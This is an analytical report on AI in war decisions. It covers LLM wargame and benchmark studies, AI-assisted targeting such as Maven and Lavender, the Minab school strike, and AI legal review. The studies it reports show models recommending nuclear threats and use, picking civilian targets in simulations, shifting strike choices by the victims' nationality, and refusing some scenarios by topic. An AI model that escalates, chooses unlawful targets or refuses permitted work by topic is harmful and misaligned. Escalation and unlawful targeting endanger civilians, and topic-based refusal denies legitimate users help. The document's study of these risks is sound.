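Payne's models played leaders and had to pick a single action from a list that someone else had written. Advising a leader is a different task, because an adviser writes the list and can include options it would not pick itself, such as a ceasefire proposal.

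In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory let models write their own moves and set their own aims. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute went to the brink but found a way out. The same happened when one country had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objective rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and they cannot say whether the absence of set goals or the freedom to write moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

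If they are right, this should be only limited comfort to leaders, who usually do state an objective. "How can we stop this project before it is finished?" contains an objective, unlike "What should we make of this report?" A model might list very different options in response to the two questions, and a head of government in a hurry is more likely to ask the first.

League and Dawson also ran some Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record. Nobody has used a decisive AI capability, so there is no record of its use to reproduce, and a model might instead draw on the closest subject in its training data, which could be nuclear strategy.

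### Models asked for a recommendation

A benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI comes closer to real advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state in 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. They asked each model every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

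In these crises, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. Depending on the model, between 8% and 22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight models, so a rough comparison with Payne is possible. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often, a small shift next to a jump from 175 to 900. Alarming language alone may therefore have less effect than a last turn or rules that reward escalation, but a single multiple-choice question is too unlike a long game for the comparison to settle this.

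The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asks once can't tell whether another run would give a different answer. Asking five times would take minutes, and disagreement would be a useful warning. Agreement would be less informative, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

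Jensen and colleagues then repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. A fixed list can therefore leave out conciliatory ideas that a model would propose if the format allowed it. This is another reason to interpret the eight unused concessions in Payne's games cautiously.

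Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists included no option to consult allies, signal privately or ask for more information. On Payne's ladder, the only step that involved gathering information was a military probe, which combined reconnaissance flights with border incursions. Neither study can therefore show whether a model would advise a leader to wait, which may be the most valuable option before an irreversible choice.

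Wording can change the advice even when the facts stay the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, which took escalatory actions 10.7% of the time at first and 28.6% of the time when the scenario was framed around coercion. The commentator Samuel Fitoussi ran a cruder, informal test on newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), where a country can save 1,000 of its own civilians only by a strike that kills 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times out of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A ministry could easily run a similar test by swapping the countries' names in its own request and seeing whether the advice changes.

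### Comparisons with people

A model's list of options matters most if it differs from the one a human staff would have written. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon to select targets.

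The simulated discussions may matter more today than those scores, which describe old models. The researchers had each model write a debate among team members. The members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through argument. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. An official who asked such a model to play the foreign ministry and the generals would have received a debate in which nobody really objected. The researchers expected better models to write better debates, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o already did somewhat better than GPT-3.5.

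People were more aggressive than AI in a small comparison described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), in which a human council and an AI council handled a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The human council threatened force and launched offensive cyber operations, while the AI council recommended more defensive steps to minimize confrontation. Faster staff work from that AI might have calmed the human council.

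All of these studies compare models with people or with one another. A leader's decision depends on what people do after they read the model's list, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future work. In the institute's later game, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played against an AI-run Russia, so the AI was their opponent, not their adviser. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, describes the centre's first wargame experiment on teams of people and AI, held in November 2025. A direct test for the head of government's case would give some teams a list written by a model and others one written by human staff, set both a short deadline, and record which options each team never discussed.

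## Military use: how the time saved has been spent

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets since at least 2017. When software shortens the analysis, commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully, or they can strike more targets sooner. The head of government in the example would have a similar choice after receiving three weeks' work in an hour.

### From sensor to strike

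The American military started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, then withdrew after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, now has tools for almost every stage of an attack. Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia list these tools in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*.

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on a single screen. Recognition software marks and tracks objects and people of interest. An officer picks one as a possible target, which takes a "few clicks" in a Pentagon demonstration described in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. Other tools then propose and rank ways of attacking the target, match it with available forces and estimate civilian harm. Someone approves or rejects the strike, and the software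 helps assess the damage afterwards. During the war with Iran, Maven also ran Anthropic's language model Claude, which helped generate and prioritise targets, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, said at a Palantir event that these steps once "literally took hours", LexisNexis reports.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign against Iran, has said publicly that people make the final decisions, and Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But a person can approve a target after an hour's study or after a glance. Hüsch and colleagues consider the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear, and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses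 told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### More checking or more targets

When software cuts the staff a job needs from 2,000 people to about 20, as Maven did for the XVIII Airborne Corps, a commander can choose to keep some of the people saved and have them check the results. Suppose a force wants to prepare 1,000 targets in a day and everyone works a twelve-hour shift. With 2,000 people, each target gets 24 hours of work, and with 20 people it gets about 14 minutes. If the force kept 200 people and assigned 180 of them to checking, each target would get more than two hours of human review, and the force would still have cut its staff by nine-tenths. The 20 soldiers weren't necessarily careless, since software had taken over much of the work, but the saving left a lot of room for extra checking.

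The best-known reports of quick approvals come from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample, found that about 90% of the names were right, and from then on let officers act on the list with little further review. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and confirming that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors. The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a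 database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Better detection can also lead directly to additional attacks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, the Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. It did not show who was inside, and the ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. According to a survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home. Two died and the survivor lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim.

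Shabibi also analysed American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which increased. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can say how much it contributed to the increase.

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 5,500 by 11 March, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 after 38 days. If each target got one reviewer and the reviewers worked around the clock, the longest possible average review was the elapsed time multiplied by the number of reviewers, divided by the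 number of targets.

| Period | Targets struck | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | 3 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |

These are limits on last-minute review and don't measure how long anyone took. The military may have approved many of the targets weeks or years earlier, in which case an officer on the day only had to confirm that nothing had changed. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be true if the software mostly ranked targets from existing lists.

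Most of the evidence suggests that militaries have used the time saved to take more action. Cooper praised AI for cutting work from hours or days to seconds and for letting leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that officers have very little time to review each one. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Hüsch and colleagues add that the US had gutted the authorities responsible for limiting it.

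This doesn't prove that review got worse. Nobody has published how long officers spent on each target before Maven, and the software may have caught mistakes that tired people would have missed. The number of targets that officers dropped after a second look would help show whether review got worse, but the White House counted the targets struck instead.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and many families were still on their way to pick up their children.

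The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so the best available account comes from officials who spoke to reporters, from members of Congress and from a UN inquiry. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard still used. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). The UN inquiry concluded that the school "was the intended point of impact" (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

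According to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. In a separate letter, Kaine (2026) complains that the military kept revalidating the site as a target after publicly available data clearly showed it was a school.

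The Pentagon's platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts that told users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

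If these reports are right, the military had an analyst who spotted the error, several later reviews and an automatic alert, but no rule that kept a target off the list until somebody had confirmed that the data were current. The military would have had time to follow such a rule. If confirming what a building is used for takes half an hour, 20 people working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in two and a half days, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. The same 20 people could have checked all 13,000 targets in about 33 days, and the military took 38 days to strike them. This assumes that half an hour is enough and that recent pictures exist, and neither would be true for every target.

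AI's part in the strike is much less clear. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* think the base was a "deliberate target" that planners had chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades. People would have reviewed such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Hüsch and colleagues also call the strike a human error, though they think AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking or modelling the target or choosing the weapon. O'Connor, however, mentions reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with the old data and the ignored warnings. The public still doesn't know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, ranked it highly or only passed on its coordinates.

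AI could have made such an error more or less likely, depending on how it was used. Lewis says that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. But software that searched every intelligence tool for remarks about a site might have found the analyst's 2019 note. In the theory of waiting's worked example, an out-of-date file misled both the staff and the AI. The file at Minab was also out of date, but somebody had already written down the correction.

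The military was slow to study the mistake. It normally assesses a noteworthy strike in three stages, the last of which is a review of all the relevant intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, it finished the first two within a week and could tell that the US was responsible, but by early July it had not asked for the third. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. An American official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that its findings needed further work because the failures went back years. One of the sources suspected a different motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the agency that wrote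 it was later fired.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that no clear public rule requires the military to slow down after grave harm to civilians. Commanders could therefore keep up the pace while only a handful of officers knew what had gone wrong.

### Deciding before the operation

The strikes on the nuclear sites are also Burak Oktenli's main example in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, which argues for deliberating in advance. On the night of 21 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The crews decided very little that night, because over several years engineers had designed and tested the bomb for deeply buried targets and planners had worked out how many each site needed. In Oktenli's view, this let people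 exercise judgement without time pressure. He contrasts it with the 2026 campaign, which compressed targeting to seconds and so removed the interval in which somebody would have checked the data on Minab.

Armed forces decide in advance in several ways. Oktenli distinguishes the scripted strike of June 2025 from pre-delegated authority, in which a local commander receives permission beforehand to use certain weapons within set rules. Automated air defences, such as the Patriot in auto-fire mode, go further, though Summers notes that they work only within narrow limits that a person has set beforehand. Soviet planners did something similar with a different aim when they built nuclear forces that could wait for confirmation of an attack.

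Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that the 2025 operation was easier because it had a few fixed targets that analysts had watched for years. Oktenli accepts that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the school was not hard to find either, and that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the data was still accurate. The second is that no military can script every operation. Oktenli agrees, and asks only that every operation, however fast, include a point where someone exercises real authority and validates the data, and that this point be open to later inspection.

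The comparison is still weaker evidence than Oktenli takes it to be. If one target in a thousand rests on a fatal mistake, an operation with three targets has a 99.7% chance of avoiding one, however its planners work. The absence of such a mistake in the June 2025 operation is therefore almost no evidence that its method was better.

The Minab strike also seems to have been decided in advance. If Semafor's sources are right, the base came from a list that the military had compiled over decades, and people had days or years to correct it. Speed may explain why commanders bypassed the warnings, but the error existed long before the rush. The facts behind an advance decision can change before anyone carries it out. Oktenli's demand for a point at which someone validates the data would therefore address this problem only if the validation happened shortly before the strike.

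Years of testing could show that a bomb would penetrate a mountain without showing whether bombing it was a good idea. The later assessment found that the strikes had not destroyed Iran's capabilities, which suggests that even a well-rehearsed operation may achieve less than a president expects.

Oktenli's argument is strongest on alliances. A NATO country that contributes forces can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks its own rules, a right known as a "red card". Its commander needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before using that right. If the targeting cycle lasts seconds, the commander cannot use the right even though it still formally exists.

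### Why distrust does not slow approvals

The soldiers in the Israeli experiments trusted an AI less than human intelligence officers, which is hard to reconcile with approvals in 20 seconds.

Part of the reason may be that the organisation had already decided how far to trust the machine. According to +972, the Israeli army authorised officers to rely on Lavender's list after checking a sample and accepting the result. An individual officer's doubts matter much less after that. A volunteer in an experiment has no such authorisation, and no superior asking for more targets.

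Even an officer who suspects that a name is wrong may need an hour and another source to check it, and may have neither. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, argues that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets meaningfully. In experiments that did not involve soldiers, people under time pressure relied too heavily on advice they saw before deciding.

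In war, people can come to trust a machine more than a colleague. One of the Israeli officers told +972 about trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The volunteers in the experiments compared an AI with calm human analysts, but calm analysts may not have been the alternative to AI in Gaza in late 2023.

The reports may also exaggerate how common quick approvals are. The six officers chose to speak to journalists, so they are not a random sample, and the 20-second figure came from one officer describing their own practice. In Iran, a short final approval could have followed a much longer review.

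At Minab, people disregarded software warnings. Distrust of a machine can speed up an attack when the machine flags its data as old, and slows one only when the machine recommends attacking. Commanders under pressure to produce targets may accept outputs that add to the list and ignore those that would shorten it. A few reports from two armies can't establish this, but researchers could test it by adding warnings about old data and a daily quota to a replica system.

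### From a thousand targets to one decision

Targeting staff are rushed largely because they have many targets, and each minute spent on one leaves a minute less for the next. A head of government deciding whether to attack a rival's computing centres has a single decision to make and could spend the whole three weeks on it, so the 86-second figure has no equivalent there. Any hurry would come from the rival's progress or from impatient advisers. Reporters on Maven have mostly described how officers chose and struck targets, so their accounts provide little evidence about how Trump decided to go to war or whether AI shortened that decision.

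An army that accepts a target list with 10% errors is judging it by its average results, although each wrong strike is irreversible for the people it kills. A leader who makes only one choice can't rely on an average, and a 10% chance of a false premise would be twice the figure that justified a long pause in the worked example. Militaries can also correct later strikes if they study the early ones, but a decisive capability might be used only once.

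The most transferable lesson is that people had time to deliberate and did not use it. Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings even though planning had lasted for weeks, and their workload did not force them to put an unverified building on the opening day's list. A leader who wants to act could likewise bypass a warning about an intelligence report.

The distinction between what is permitted and what is wise applies to targeting too. In British targeting doctrine, Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether the military could strike lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still divide an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement. AI has mostly sped up finding targets and planning how to hit them. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and that targeting systems don't address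 whether more strikes bring strategic success. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. This shows that a military can choose and hit targets extremely fast without getting closer to what its government wants. It is not in itself evidence against AI, because a slower campaign might have failed as well.

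The two kinds of decision also overlap. Wrecking every rival project would mean attacking a list of computing centres, which an AI could assemble in minutes from databases last updated at different times. One entry might be a building that an AI company sold to a hospital network the year before. The head of government would approve the whole list and probably never look at that entry.

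## Legal review done or assisted by AI

The head of government in the example would want a legal memorandum before attacking the rivals' computing centres, and an AI could write one in seconds. But a lawyer who reviews an attack may also object to it, leave a record and take time, so even a good memorandum replaces only part of the review.

### Three kinds of review

Lawyers can review a weapon before the armed forces adopt it, a particular strike before a commander orders it, and the decision to use force at all.

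| Subject of the review | Who reviews it | How long they have | What the lawyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new weapon | Military or government lawyers, often using the maker's test data | Often months or years, alongside procurement | Advise; a finding that normal use is unlawful should block the weapon |
| A strike | Lawyers attached to the command | Days for a planned target, minutes or seconds for a fleeting one | Advise; the commander decides |
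| The use of force | The government's senior lawyers | As long as the crisis and the leader allow | Advise; a leader may find it hard to act without a favourable opinion |

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja explain that officials weigh the result alongside technical, strategic and ethical advice, so they may decide against adopting a weapon that the review found lawful.

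The software that wrecks computing centres would probably need a legal review, but the AI that recommended using it might not, because states have to decide whether reviews cover systems that only inform decisions. Goussac and Liivoja would look at what the software does, not at whether the word "weapon" fits it. A review can also go out of date when a developer retrains or replaces the model. A rule suggested on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, would trigger a new review when this happens.

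The Cove also describes a hypothetical strike that a commander must authorise within 90 seconds, with 30 of those seconds for the legal officer. It lists five questions for the lawyer to ask, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, and the commander should have that time if the question matters.

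American commanders take advice from military lawyers, called judge advocates, but remain responsible for the decision, as Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Beyond that, the law sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process a military may use AI.

The law on whether to use force is separate from targeting law. It consists mainly of the UN Charter's prohibition on force and its exceptions, such as self-defence. A war can therefore be illegal even if every strike in it complies with targeting law. Legal review of a decision to use force has no standard length. Britain's Attorney General gave formal advice on Iraq only ten days before the Cabinet decided to invade.

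### What a review produces

A lawyer's review gives a government an answer about the law, a person who can object, a record for later investigators, and time. Suppose a memorandum says an attack would be lawful self-defence because a rival's attack is imminent. The government's lawyer might ask why a capability that is two months away counts as an imminent attack. An AI could raise the same doubt, but the lawyer can also refuse to sign until somebody produces evidence, warn other ministers, or resign. Other news may arrive while the lawyer waits for the evidence.

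An AI memo answers the legal question, and the answer may well be correct. The memo also provides part of the record if someone keeps the question, the output and the name of the model. But it doesn't add time for deliberation, and it may remove the last reason to wait until the next day before deciding.

There is more dispute about whether software can act as the objector. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* discuss designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and requiring this by law in some settings. Such a refusal could stop an attack that couldn't be carried out without the agent. It would do much less to stop a leader who only wanted a memorandum, because the leader could ask another model, and ministers wouldn't know about the refusal unless someone told them.

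### AI for military lawyers

In January 2022 the company VISIMO (2022) announced that it and West Point had won an early-stage US Air Force award to develop an AI legal assistant. The assistant was meant to "significantly speed up legal advising" on the use of force, and the company said that judge advocates were not equipped to keep pace with modern combat. Its chief data scientist said that their largely manual process put troops in danger, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates*. VISIMO has a commercial interest in presenting the time lawyers take purely as a drawback. But some Air Force lawyers share the concern, and The JAG Reporter, their professional journal, lists an article titled "Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers".

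DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models* describes more ordinary uses, such as drafting documents and courtroom arguments. Military lawyers have to protect their clients' confidences and sensitive government information. They can leave sensitive details out of their questions to a model, but DeLaCerda warns that more abstract questions get less useful answers. This problem would be extreme for a lawyer reviewing a secret attack, unless the model ran on a system cleared for that information. DeLaCerda also expects that lawyers will increasingly have to ask whether avoiding these tools breaches their duty to represent clients competently.

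In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gave its whole workforce a special version of Google's Gemini. A Reddit user posted what appeared to be an early exchange with the chatbot, which Wilkins describes in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel...*. The user asked it to imagine a commander who ordered a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then ordered a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot answered that the second order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it.

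The question put to the chatbot closely matched a real strike in the Caribbean. The White House said Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the follow-up attack and defended him, PBS News Hour reported. Wilkins writes that Straight Arrow News found a military source who had received a similar answer from the chatbot. According to The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth's Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes*, a military source pointed reporters to the Reddit thread, so the confirmation may be less independent than it sounds.

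If the exchange is genuine, a model on the government's own system gave an employee the answer that conduct the government was defending was a crime. A junior officer might hesitate to say that to an admiral. But the chatbot could not have prevented the strike, because it went online afterward. The user had also stated the facts in a way that left little room for doubt. A commander who believed the survivors were still a threat would have described them differently, and might have received a different answer.

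### How well models apply the law of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, many of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The listed average scores range from 81.1% to 95.4%. Models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning than on clearly structured rules. A few refused to answer some questions, apparently because of words such as "engage".

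One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which is what the commander needs to know.

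For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. They removed the countries' names and included legal complications such as human shields and protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. When the researchers compressed one of these to make it faster, its score fell from 31% to 7.5%.

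Most violations happened because the model did not notice that a constraint applied. This matters for legal review because lawyers are often most useful when they raise an issue nobody asked about. Even 92% is low for a complicated plan, since a plan with ten constraints would have about a 43% chance of respecting all of them if errors were independent.

Li and colleagues used three language models to mark the answers against checklists written by military law experts, and all three were also among the models tested. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher, so the pattern of refusals is probably more durable evidence than the scores. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though those were just as violent. A refusal may therefore reflect a company's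 caution about a topic rather than the law.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied which targets AI models choose in simulated wars. In each simulation, one model played six governments for 14 turns, and each government could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military sites, facilities with both civilian and military uses, and purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models that are now old.

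Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Assuming every government used all its actions, Llama chose a civilian target in about 1.4% of them.

For strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, average expected civilian deaths also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are rough, because Drinkall based the value for each kind of target on three historical attacks.

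GPT-4o also took the ARMOR test and tied for the highest score, 95.4%. Evidently a model can answer questions about the law of war correctly and still choose unlawful targets when its task is to play a government. An official who asks an AI for options should therefore not assume that it has removed the illegal ones, and should request a separate legal review of each option.

All three studies concentrate on how forces fight. They provide little evidence on whether a model can judge if a state may lawfully attack because a rival will have a decisive capability in two months. Lawyers would disagree about that, so it would be hard to mark a model's answers in a benchmark.

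### Less time and fewer reviewers

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argued in August 2026 that AI targeting leaves too little time for the judgement that the law requires. Their paper, *Testing the Limits*, points out that AI companies' safety tests do not cover international law or military decision support. Tests in calm conditions also reveal little about officers working under pressure from superiors. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove, before using a system, that it allows proper review, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

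The number of people available to object has also fallen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025 that Pete Hegseth was removing the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Shoker and Dorsey add that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

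That centre also reported that new AI software cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, nine people could do the work of 300 on that one task. The remaining staff could check far more than 40 people did before, if commanders gave them the time and acted on what they found. But as Shoker and Dorsey point out, faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

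They also give a legal argument for using the saved time for checking. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions. If software makes an extra precaution feasible, an army that has the software may have to take it, so better technology can raise the legal standard.

### Whether quick advice restrains leaders

Supporters of quick legal advice can argue that it raises objections earlier. In the Iraq case, the formal advice came so late that a refusal would have been very damaging. An AI could have raised the legal problems with every option in the first week of planning, and again each time the plan changed. Officers too junior to have a lawyer at hand could also consult it.

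There is some evidence that software can raise such objections, including the GenAI.mil exchange. Li and colleagues also found that models committed fewer violations when they reasoned explicitly before recommending an action. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that detects civilians whom targeting staff might miss and lets the staff confirm or reject each detection. None of this shows that a commander called off a strike because of the software, and at Minab commanders reportedly bypassed automatic warnings.

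The opposing worry is that a leader can keep asking until a model supplies a justification. Suppose a model calls the attack unlawful nine times out of ten. If its answers vary independently, a leader who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one "lawful", and one who asks 22 times has a 90% chance. Asking 22 times would take minutes. The leader could also reword the facts or switch models. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that GenAI.mil has added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini, which makes switching easier.

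There is no known case of a head of government shopping among models for permission to attack, and the evidence that one might do so is also indirect. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to the same question about escalation, but the researchers did not ask for legal opinions. On a clear case, such as killing shipwrecked survivors, a model might give the same answer every time.

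Before AI, leaders could already seek favorable legal advice by choosing agreeable lawyers or giving them convenient facts. Blair, for example, supplied the disputed fact on which the Attorney General's advice relied. But every lawyer a leader consults is a witness who may talk, whereas repeated requests to a chatbot may leave no witnesses. The danger is therefore greatest when only the leader sees the answers. If the government's lawyer automatically receives every answer, the lawyer can treat repeated requests as a warning sign, and quick advice is more likely to restrain the leader.

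### Who answers for the decision

Formally, AI has not changed who is responsible. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the person using an AI tool and that person's superiors must answer for whether its use is lawful. It is harder to establish afterwards what those people knew and why they acted. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that anyone investigating the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

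An AI legal memo could help either side in an investigation of a commander's order. A commander whose memo contained a warning that the order was illegal can hardly claim ignorance, while one whose memo described it as lawful may claim to have relied on that advice in good faith. A file containing only the favourable answer would be misleading, so investigators would need every question put to the model and every output.

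In *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (Coral Bell School, Australian National University, 2026), Sarah Logan argues that democracies hold leaders to account largely through documents such as minutes and memoranda. President Truman's library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. AI does not produce such documents about how it reached a recommendation. Many researchers respond by trying to make AI explainable, but Logan thinks people can be held to account without complete certainty about how the AI worked.

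Logan uses the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia as a model. Its judges could not assess DNA analysis or satellite imagery themselves, so they relied on corroboration, contestability and authentication. Forensic evidence from mass graves supported what survivors had told them. In one trial, defence experts challenged the DNA matching, and the judges concluded that the challenge had made the prosecution's evidence more convincing. For a decision to go to war, this would mean comparing an AI's recommendation with other sources, letting people or competing systems challenge it, and establishing where its data came from.

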